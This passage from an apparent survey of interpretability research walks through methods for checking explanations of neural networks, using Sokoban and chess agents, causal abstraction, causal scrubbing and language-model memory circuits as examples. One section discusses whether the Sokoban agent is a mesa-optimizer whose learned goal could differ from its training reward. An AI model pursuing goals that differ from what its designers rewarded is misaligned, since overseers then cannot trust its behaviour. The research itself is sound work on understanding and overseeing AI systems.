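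In the training checkpoints, the competition between directions was absent after 10 million steps and fully formed after 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The connections then became stronger, but the pattern stayed the same.

### The learned-optimizer claim

Taufeeque and colleagues say their agent shows that mesa-optimizers exist, and that its internal planning process and learned value function can both be identified. They define a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, as an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry that the goal of such a system might differ from the one its designers rewarded.

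A value function estimates how much future reward a situation or an action will lead to. The researchers argue that activations in path channels play a similar role. Targets raise the activation of moves that lead to them, and obstacles lower it. The effect spreads back along the path to the box, where the agent chooses the direction with the strongest activation.

The training reward includes a penalty for every step, so a correct value function would rate a long route lower than a short one. To test whether the network does this, the researchers started it with two partly built routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network therefore usually chooses short routes because it finishes them sooner,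 not because it rates them more highly.

This result supports a narrower interpretation, that activation measures how well a route is connected so far rather than how much reward it will bring. Under this interpretation, the network spreads activation from boxes and targets, cancels it at obstacles, and keeps the connection that forms first or most strongly. This procedure finds good routes in most levels without comparing their values.

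The 2024 paper took a cautious position of this kind. It concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) has plans but does not search, where search means generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The researchers looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The number of thinking steps that a level required was also only weakly related to how much work a standard search algorithm needed to solve it.

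The later findings answer part of this objection, since several routes can be active at once and the network has a mechanism for selecting among them. But the experiment with the two partly built routes makes it doubtful that the mechanism selects by value. The network has an output that estimates future reward, and both papers suggest that this output works largely by counting the squares on the planned path. If so, the network has information about path length but doesn't use it to choose between routes.

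Other results suggest that more than simple connection is involved. In Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, the agent with extra thinking time no longer pushed a box straight onto a target, because that would have blocked the way to another box. This requires some interaction between plans for different boxes. A useful further test would offer two routes that the network completes at the same time and with equal strength, where only one leaves the rest of the level solvable. If the network reliably chose that one, its choice would depend on consequences beyond the route itself.

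The agent qualifies as a mesa-optimizer under the 2025 paper's broad definition, since it builds, revises and follows plans that lead to a goal. The case is incomplete under the 2024 definition of search, because nobody has shown that the agent compares plans by their predicted value. Safety researchers worry about agents whose goals differ from their training reward, but the evidence on this is also limited. The only known difference in this agent is that its apparent goal ignores path length, which is harmless here.

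### What the explanation leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial explanation. Of the 96 channels, 21 have no label, and the 29 combined channels have only a loose one. They say the unlabeled channels are not very useful, but they erased these channels only together with the 16 other non-path channels, so it isn't clear how much of the 10.5% loss came from the unlabeled ones.

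Even the labeled channels contain more than their labels describe. The researchers predicted each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels, 0.48 for combined channels and 0.40 for unlabeled ones. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because their simple prediction couldn't capture routes that the network evaluated and discarded, or plans that were still forming.

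The analysis also mostly leaves out the LSTM's cell values, although these can hold information that the outputs lack. The plan passes from round to round mainly through the outputs and the kernels that read them. Replacing the cell values with their averages at the start of each step reduced performance by 21.3%, while doing the same to the outputs left the agent unable to solve any level. Leaving out the cell values is reasonable for a first account, but a complete account would have to explain the drop in performance when they are replaced.

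Some behavior is also unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The known mechanisms don't explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason. These cases could help show what the unlabeled channels do. An investigator could take two nearly identical levels in which the agent makes different choices and swap those channels between them.

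## Checking whether an explanation is correct

Being able to record, edit and replay every part of a system may not be enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested common neuroscience methods on a simulated MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand. The methods produced many results but did not come close to explaining how the chip works.

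### A fully recorded microprocessor

The simulation covered 3,510 transistors and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording recorded ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, so the recordings cover only their startup.

An engineer would explain the chip in layers. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in a few registers. Adders do the arithmetic. They are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

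To find out what each transistor in a microprocessor does, Jonas and Kording forced it permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others each stopped two and 186 stopped only one. The transistors in the last group carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. The other methods had similar problems.

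| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | Strong relationships for a few transistors | The examples shown do not directly control brightness |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms resembling those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
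| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall not the reverse | The influence goes both ways |
| Summarizing all transistors with six signals | Some signals match the clock and the switch between reading and writing | This is correct but explains little about the processing |

The removal test was cruder than it had to be. Forcing a transistor on is an extreme edit, and a small arithmetic error and a stopped clock can both keep the first frame from appearing. Jonas and Kording say that the removals would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that someone who knew about adders could have looked for one.

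### What changes with a trained agent

Lindsay argues that trained networks are a better test of these methods than a chip. Their units add up weighted inputs, as neurons roughly do, so the methods' assumptions fit them better. She also sees an advantage in not knowing the answer beforehand, because researchers who know it may steer a method towards it and then credit the method with the discovery. But not knowing the answer makes it harder to tell when a method has failed, so a first test on an agent with a readable memory is still useful.

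A more suitable system is not enough, because removing one part at a time also gave misleading results in a trained network of only 19 neurons (described below). The better reply to the microprocessor study is that it searched for patterns without a stated algorithm to test. Jonas and Kording accept that testing would be fairly easy if someone could guess the right structure. With an agent, an investigator can propose an algorithm, design a task that isolates it, and check whether the proposed algorithm fails.

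### Predictions, new levels and new seeds

The first check is to write down the predicted result of a new edit before making it. In the earlier agent with three carriers of the cue, flipping one carrier after a left cue lowered the probability of a left turn to 88.1%. That result also fits a wrong explanation, in which only this carrier matters and the agent has a fixed preference for turning left. If a second carrier is flipped as well, the correct explanation predicts that the probability will be 11.9%, while the wrong one still predicts 88.1%.

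Good predictions alone don't show that someone has found the algorithm. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a system that learned, without a stated algorithm, to predict the effects of edits to its own parts. Giving it 56 paired edits to learn from instead of 4 cut its average error on untried edits from 0.0335 to 0.0148 over 30 new seeds. A fitted predictor like this is a useful baseline. An explanation should match its accuracy with fewer examples or stay accurate where the predictor fails.

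The next check is to test the explanation on levels that weren't used to develop it. These should include levels where competing explanations predict different behavior. In the maze agent's training levels, "it goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the top-right corner" predict nearly the same behavior. A few levels with the cheese at the bottom left would help distinguish these explanations far more than a thousand more levels like the training ones.

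After that, the investigator should repeat the analysis on agents trained from other seeds. The units will differ between agents, so the investigator should use the same procedure to find and label them each time. Otherwise, the investigator can keep adjusting the labels until every network seems to fit the explanation.

### Keeping edits within the normal range

An edit can activate a mechanism that the network never uses in ordinary play, even if every number in the edited state comes from a real run. Suppose two units' normal states all lie within a distance of 1 from zero, and two runs have the states (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Taking the first unit's value from the first run and the second unit's value from the second run gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that exchanging individual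 values this way must eventually produce abnormal states for most shapes the normal states can form.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score answers from language models, includes an automatic check. It measures how far an edited activation a is from normal with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)],

where μ is the average of the recorded activations and Σ describes how they vary together. For one unit, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. By default, the library flags edits with D above 2. It treats a flagged edit as a serious problem if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output.

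That threshold won't suit every agent, because the average of D² over normal states equals the number of units. A typical state of a 512-unit network, for example, has a D of about 23. An investigator should set the threshold using normal states that were not used to calculate μ and Σ. The measure can also miss abnormal states. If a unit is always either 5 or 7 and its average is 6, an edit to 6 has a D of 0 even though the unit never has that value. Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded state would detect this.

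### Backup pathways and edits that cancel

Removing an important unit can have little effect if a spare unit takes over, as in the first section's example. Removing a second unit can also repair the damage caused by removing the first.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) studied a network of 19 neurons that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Removing a connection that ran from one neuron back to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. But removing that neuron and all 11 of its connections, including the one to itself, did no damage.

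The neuron stood for the action "do nothing". An input excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. The table simplifies what happened.

| Self-connection | Exciting input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Plays normally |
| Intact | Removed | Plays normally |
| Removed | Intact | Does nothing too often |
| Removed | Removed | Plays normally |

Fakhar and Hilgetag ranked the parts by their Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, over all possible orders of adding the parts. If normal play counts as 1 and doing nothing as 0, adding the self-connection changes the score by 0 when the input is absent and by +1 when it is present, an average of +0.5. Adding the input changes the score by −1 when the self-connection is absent and by 0 when it is present, an average of −0.5. The estimates for the real network had the same signs,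 although the input had seemed unimportant when it alone was removed.

Shapley values show which parts to examine but not what those parts do. Fakhar and Hilgetag worked out the mechanism by looking at the neurons' activity. Testing combinations also soon requires a lot of computation, since a 512-unit network has 130,816 pairs. A practical compromise is to test pairs among the units in the explanation and any other units whose activity changes when one of those is silenced. This may still miss some interactions. Tomaszewski's system reliably detected parts that could replace each other but not parts that worked only together.

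### What the explanation leaves out

A correct explanation can still cover only part of the behavior. Jonas and Kording mention the demanding standard of understanding a part well enough to replace it with an artificial one. To apply this standard to an agent, an investigator can write the proposed rule as a short program, use it to set the relevant activations, and measure how much reward the agent loses.

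Measuring agreement on single actions can understate how much an explanation misses, because errors add up over a level and may fall on the few moves that decide whether the level can still be solved.

Another useful check is whether the explanation includes parts it doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three requirements into statistical tests: the proposed parts must preserve the behavior, the behavior must depend on those parts in particular, and none of them should be unnecessary.

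### Testing a stated algorithm

Causal abstraction combines several of these checks in one procedure. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduced it for neural networks, using a network that adds numbers as an example.

1. State a simpler algorithm, with named variables.
2. Map each variable to part of the network's activations.
3. Run the network on two inputs and copy one variable's activations from the second run into the first. Make the same swap in the algorithm.
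4. Compare the two outputs.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps for which the outputs match.

Suppose an agent has to combine a cue with a rule. The cue c is +1 for left and −1 for right. The rule r is +1 if the agent should turn in the cued direction and −1 if it should turn in the opposite direction. The proposed algorithm turns left when c × r = +1. The network has two units, u₁ = c + r and u₂ = c − r, and its score difference is d = 3(|u₁| − |u₂|).

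| c | r | u₁ | u₂ | d | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −6 | 0.2% |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −6 | 0.2% |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 99.8% |

A mapping that treats u₁ as the cue and u₂ as the rule fails, even though u₁ is never negative after a left cue and never positive after a right one. To test it, we start with a run where c = +1 and r = +1, and swap in the cue from a run where c = −1 and r = +1. The algorithm now has c = −1 and r = +1, so it turns right. In the network, u₁ changes from 2 to 0 while u₂ stays at 0, which gives d = 0 and a 50% chance of each turn.

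A second mapping computes the cue as (u₁ + u₂)/2 and the rule as (u₁ − u₂)/2. The same swap changes the cue from +1 to −1 and leaves the rule at +1. Converting back gives u₁ = 0 and u₂ = −2, so d = −6 and the agent turns right 99.8% of the time, as the algorithm predicts.

There are 16 ways to choose the two runs. With the second mapping, swapping the cue gives the predicted turn in all 16. With the first, it does so in only four, where the two runs are the same and the swap changes nothing. In another eight, the agent is equally likely to turn either way, and in the remaining four it makes the wrong turn. The algorithm was correct, but the first mapping put its variables in the wrong place.

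Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds the second mapping automatically. It adjusts a rotation of the activations until the swaps work as well as possible. It reached 100% accuracy in one case, but perfect matches are rare in practice. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore uses the accuracy as a graded measure of how faithful an algorithm is.

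### When too many algorithms pass

A perfect score doesn't mean that an algorithm is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork, and many reproduced the behavior perfectly. Two competing algorithms also passed every swap, each at several places in the network. The task has only four possible inputs, so few swaps could distinguish the candidates. A richer task might eliminate some of them, but an investigator would have to test the rival algorithms to find out.

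The problem gets much worse if the mapping can take any form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then work like a lookup table that supplies whatever the algorithm requires. In the paper's experiments, flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

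The untrained-network control from the section on probes also applies here. If the same search for a mapping succeeds on an untrained agent, its success on the trained one is weak evidence for the explanation. Restricting the mapping to linear functions also helps, but it can lead researchers to reject a correct explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, which a linear mapping could miss. A reasonable approach is to start with linear mappings and, if a more complex one is necessary, to report how much better it does on the trained network than on an untrained one.

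### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by making every replacement that should leave the agent's behavior unchanged if the explanation is correct. It keeps the explanation's variables the same, replaces everything else with activations from randomly chosen runs, and checks whether the agent still performs as well. The swaps above instead changed a variable and checked for a predicted change in output.

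Suppose the rule reverses the cue in 10% of the example agent's walks, and someone proposes that the agent just follows the cue. If that were correct, replacing the agent's whole state with the state from any other walk with the same cue should not affect its turn. After such replacements, the agent turns correctly when the two walks also have the same rule, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and the original agent scores 100%, the explanation recovers about 64% of the performance, even though it ignores the rule completely. In the walks with a reversed cue, however, the agent now turns correctly only 10% of the time, so it is important to score rare situations separately.

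Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Two explanations of how the model does this recovered 88% and 84% of its performance. A more detailed explanation that combined their claims recovered 72%, because each extra claim allows more replacements and so more ways to fail. A simple explanation of how a small language model continues repeated sequences recovered 35% of the performance, and a revised one recovered 86%.

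Scrubbing cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that omits a mechanism that normally suppresses the behavior. Its basic form requires runs in which a variable has exactly the same value. This works for a left or right cue, but for a continuous estimate of position, an investigator would have to accept approximate matches.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that he was unsure how to interpret scores like these. He came to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models, and now recommends judging work on a model's internals by whether it helps with a practical task. Small agents are a more favorable case. Another researcher replied to Shlegeris that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well.

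### Saliency maps in Atari games

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output when changed. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on these maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with additional experiments to test them.

Atrey and colleagues tested explanations based on saliency maps, using versions of Atari games that they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a gap through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. The gap was bright on the saliency map, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at it. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the gap's brightness changed with its position. The pattern also did not persist when they mirrored the ball, paddle and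 bricks together.

This is good evidence that the brightness doesn't stand for a general idea of a gap. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at gaps, because the researchers measured the map rather than where the agent sent the ball. The agent might aim at gaps in some places but not others.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, repeatedly reset it or replaced it with random numbers. All four edits changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, yet the brightness of the score hardly changed. The map correctly marked the score as important but gave almost no indication of which edits would do harm. Correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward were at most 0.27, which accounts for less than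 8% of the variation. The paper calls most of these correlations statistically insignificant, although its p-values are below 0.001 for three of the four.

The third test examined enemies in Amidar, which seemed brighter on the maps when they were close to the player. The recordings supported this for one type of map, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. The original pattern probably came from something else that varied with distance.

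Atrey and colleagues recommend stating, before a test, what the saliency map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what it should do if that is true. They studied agents without memory and warn that repeated edits would work less well on recurrent agents, which can carry the effects of one edit into the next. An investigator with full access can avoid this problem by restoring the saved hidden state before every edit.

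### Common failures

The table also includes failures from earlier sections.

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The probe measures something the hidden state adds nothing to | A probe on the observation scores just as well | Compare with observations, untrained networks and shuffled labels |
| The probe relies on channels or directions that the policy doesn't use | Decoding works but steering with the probe's weights fails | Swap activations between matched runs |
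| The explanation fits past edits only | It needs a new exception after each experiment | Write down predictions before making new edits |
| Two explanations agree on all the training levels | Both predict every recorded action | Build levels on which they disagree |
| The finding belongs to one network | The same procedure fails on other seeds | Fix the procedure, then retrain and repeat it |
| The edit creates an abnormal state | No recorded state is close to the edited one | Use smaller edits or whole states from matched runs |
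| Another part compensates or interferes | Removing two parts has an effect that the single removals don't predict | Test pairs and record the other units |
| The explanation covers only part of a mechanism | Editing the known parts works less well than changing the real object | Edit the remaining parts and measure their effect |
| The mapping is too flexible | It also succeeds on an untrained network | Restrict the mapping and test it on new runs |
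| A good average hides rare errors | Performance collapses in one type of situation | Score each type of situation separately |
| An earlier edit remains in memory | The same edit gives different results in a different order | Restore the saved hidden state before each edit |
| A picture suggests a cause | The picture stays the same when the behavior changes | Edit the game and measure the behavior itself |

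## Applying findings from small agents to larger systems

The developers of a large language model can also record every activation, change any value and repeat a calculation. Small agents still have advantages: they take little compute to run, an investigator can test them exhaustively, the simulator provides the correct answers for checking findings, and anyone can retrain them.

Given enough time, an investigator could ablate all 130,816 pairs of units in a 512-unit network. Researchers who study Qwen-3 8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, sometimes split its activations into 163,840 components in each of 36 layers. That makes 5.9 million components and about 17 trillion pairs.

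Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more Sokoban agents to see whether their findings depended on the random seed. Few people could afford to do this with a large language model, so researchers usually repeat the analysis on another existing model. Such a model differs in its data and design as well as its seed, so if the result changes, they can't tell which difference caused the change.

A long conversation has no record of right answers like the corridor simulator's, because many replies may be acceptable and the model may rely on any earlier part of the conversation.

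### Methods, mechanisms and existence proofs

Three kinds of finding might carry over from a small agent to a larger system, and they need different evidence.

A method transfers if the same procedure gives correct answers in the larger system. A mechanism transfers if the larger system does the computation in the same way. For example, a language model would share the Sokoban agent's mechanism if it also planned by extending paths from both ends. A small agent can also provide an existence proof, which holds whether or not the larger system resembles it. If one network learned to plan from reward alone, then training of that kind can produce planning, but one case doesn't show how often it does.

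Finding the same mechanism in several small networks is only weak evidence that larger systems use it. For example, Li and colleagues found closed loops in three types of recurrent network, but all three were small agents repeating the same episode.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning agent that learns to predict its environment and trains its policy on those predictions. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) searched for the weights the agent uses to store memories and act on them.

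The search used differentiable circuit extraction. Such methods typically give each weight a multiplier between 0 and 1, then optimize the multipliers to preserve the agent's behavior while pushing as many of them as possible to zero. The remaining weights form the circuit. Sobotka's circuits retained full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the agent's parameters, and they appeared early in training. Sobotka also used them to edit the agent's behavior, succeeding 90% of the time on average.

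This is encouraging for the method, but a circuit that can do the task is not necessarily the one the full agent relies on. When Sobotka applied the circuits to undertrained agents by keeping only the selected weights, the agents improved, so choosing which weights to keep can add skill that an agent lacked. Running the same search on an untrained agent would help show how much of the performance comes from the search itself.

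Researchers can also test a circuit by editing its internal states and comparing its response with the full network's. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) applies this test to a recurrent network that reasons by updating internal vectors instead of writing out its steps. A circuit of 8 of the network's 20 recurrent components gave the same output as the full network 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for random circuits of the same size. The researchers then copied internal states from one run into another. The largest effect was an increase of 63.9% in the circuit and 69.9% in the full network, so the circuit preserved most of the full network's response to edits as well as most of its outputs.

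Probes have also worked on larger agents' models of their environments. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang decoded object positions and scores from two such models, trained on Breakout and Pong. Linear probes did nearly as well as nonlinear ones. Both quantities are visible on the screen, so this result is more informative about perception than about memory.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

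Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million weights, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess when run only once per move.

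The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that had a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each solution began with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the follow-up will land should affect its choice of first move.

To test this, they made a small change to each board and copied the resulting activations into Leela's calculation on the original board, one square at a time. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, to target an ability the weaker network lacked. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the follow-up move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

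Transformers move information between positions through attention heads, each of which computes a number for every pair of positions. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. Setting the number for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. A probe predicted the follow-up's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

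Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and it is a good one because nobody built this network to demonstrate look-ahead. The result is less informative about ordinary play, because the selected puzzles were only 2.5% of the original set and had unusually many sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

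The study followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended it to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Probes predicted the seventh move better than they did on an untrained network, but still not accurately. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares of one line often led Leela to choose the other, which suggests that it had considered both. The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The layer-12 head mattered much more when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move.

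Leela and the Sokoban agent both store future moves at the squares those moves involve, and both send information from later moves back to earlier ones. These two very different networks seem to share a mechanism. But their designers gave each square its own activations, which may explain why both networks store plans by square. A language model's activations aren't laid out on a board, so it may store plans differently.

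### Solutions that the network discards

Leela can also find the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) switched off the contributions of Leela's later layers to see which move it would have chosen at each stage. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer produced the correct move but the final output was different.

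The look-ahead mechanism seemed to work in these unsolved puzzles. Edits to the follow-up's square had large effects, and probes predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97.0% of the unsolved puzzles, the network's estimate of who was winning favored the correct move over the one it chose. The correct move usually began a sacrifice, while the chosen move was usually quiet. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move was still ahead just before the last feed-forward layer, a part of the transformer that processes each square separately.

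Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They edited layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network, which then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of edit raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the effect of random edits.

These results show that the preference affects the choice, but not that the edit only recovered solutions the network had already found. The edited network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the gain may therefore come from bolder play, which tends to work well in puzzles. The last layer is useful overall, since stopping just before it lowered Leela's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670.

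An investigator who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. Finding one mechanism is an even less reliable way to predict the behavior of a larger network, where more competing mechanisms affect the output.

### Features that share units

In the first corridor agent, one unit held the cue and did nothing else. Large networks often represent many more separate properties of their input, called features, than they have units, so features have to share units.

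Suppose two units store three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only one feature is present, reading the state along its own direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A network that ignores negative readings can tell the three apart. If the first two features are present together, the reading for each is only 0.5, so the scheme works best when features rarely coincide. Setting the first unit to zero erases the first feature and lowers the readings for the other two from 1 to 0.75. Someone who ablated units one at a time would find that each unit affected several unrelated features.

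Researchers try to separate such features with transcoders. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of one feed-forward layer using a much larger set of units, most of which stay at zero for any input. This makes each active unit more likely to have a single meaning. Other tools work directly on the weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies one to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 27 billion weights.

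### Planning ahead in language models

Researchers can use transcoders to look for planning in language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to write a later word and to choose earlier words that fit that word. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant".

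The smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. It had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article, and setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where models had failed, including the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Multiplying random features did not help.

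Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which earlier researchers found that a feature for the rhyming word influenced the words leading up to it.

Language models can therefore learn the basic step of choosing a word to suit a later one. The Qwen-3 models plan much less far ahead than the Sokoban agent, whose plans can cover 50 moves. The improvement with size gives some reason to expect that much larger models would plan further.

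### Memory circuits at different model sizes

Many language-model agents keep written notes between conversations. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of memory in Qwen-3 models of four sizes. A note-keeping program, mem0, made separate calls to each model for three tasks: writing facts from a conversation, managing the stored notes (adding, updating, deleting or keeping them), and reading retrieved notes to answer a question.

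For each operation, the researchers traced 200 examples through transcoders and found the features that recurred most often. They then set the top ten to zero in new examples and measured the change in the probability of the model's preferred output. The table shows how much this change differed from the change caused by setting random features to zero.

| Model size | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
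| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, only managing had a detectable effect. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content. In one example, the smallest model replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. Models from another family, Gemma-3, showed the same order. But with a different note-keeping program that used structured notes, writing already had a detectable effect in the smallest model, so the order depends partly on the output format.

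A model with a value near zero can still have a mechanism. The smallest Qwen-3 model answered 34% of the questions correctly, so it must have had some way to extract and read facts. The analysis held attention fixed and traced only the feed-forward layers. Attention moves information from one part of a text to another, so it is an obvious place to look for the mechanism.

The effects were smaller in models with more than 4 billion weights. Mao and colleagues argue that larger models spread the computation over more features. When they ablated 100 features for writing instead of 10, the effect rose from 0.224 to 0.358 in the 8-billion model but hardly changed in the 4-billion model. This supports their explanation but doesn't fully confirm it, because the effect in the 8-billion model was still only half that in the 4-billion model. Using the same ten-feature test on every model would underestimate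 how much the larger ones rely on their circuits.

The model used the same group of late features to write and read its notes, and also to process ordinary text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, transplanting these features from one reading example to another changed 110 of 200 answers but never produced the donor's answer. The features seem to affect how the model uses its notes, but not to store the fact itself. In a corridor agent, by contrast, swapping the cue should reverse the agent's turn.

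Strengthening the circuits reliably helped only the 8-billion-parameter model, where multiplying the features by five raised fact recall from 90.0% to 93.2%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same edit reduced recall from 83.8% to 21.8%, but multiplying by ten raised it to 86.6%. This erratic response suggests that the edits put the network in abnormal states.

Mao and colleagues also used the circuits to identify which operation had caused a wrong answer. This method was right in 76.2% of 193 failures, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full record. The advantage is uncertain because it amounts to about six cases, and the correct labels came partly from a language model that agreed with people 79–84% of the time. Accuracy was lower with both the 4-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models.

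### Why a web agent invents buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied several interpretability methods to an agent on live websites. The agent, based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a list of possible actions at each step. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that the page didn't have.

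A linear probe could partly predict these errors before the agent wrote anything. Given one invalid and one valid action, it rated the invalid one as more likely to be an error 80% of the time. Adding a probe's direction to the activations corrected up to 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. At those rates, 1,000 actions would contain about 96 invalid ones instead of 326. The corrected actions weren't necessarily the best ones for the task.

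The probe direction was useful but did not explain the errors. When the researchers changed the list's text format, the edit lost much of its effect, so the direction was partly tied to the format. Editing particular attention heads and feed-forward layers corrected at most 8.9% of the invalid actions. Most of the features they extracted had no clear connection to the behavior.

The agent's memory made the cause harder to locate. A language-model agent can draw on knowledge in its weights, text in its context window, and notes or documents outside the model. In about half the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, so it could recover the element from its history when the researchers corrupted the action list. Editing one copy of a memory may therefore have no effect, as can happen when editing one unit in a small agent that has a spare. In a small recurrent agent,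 however, the investigator can replace the whole hidden state at once.

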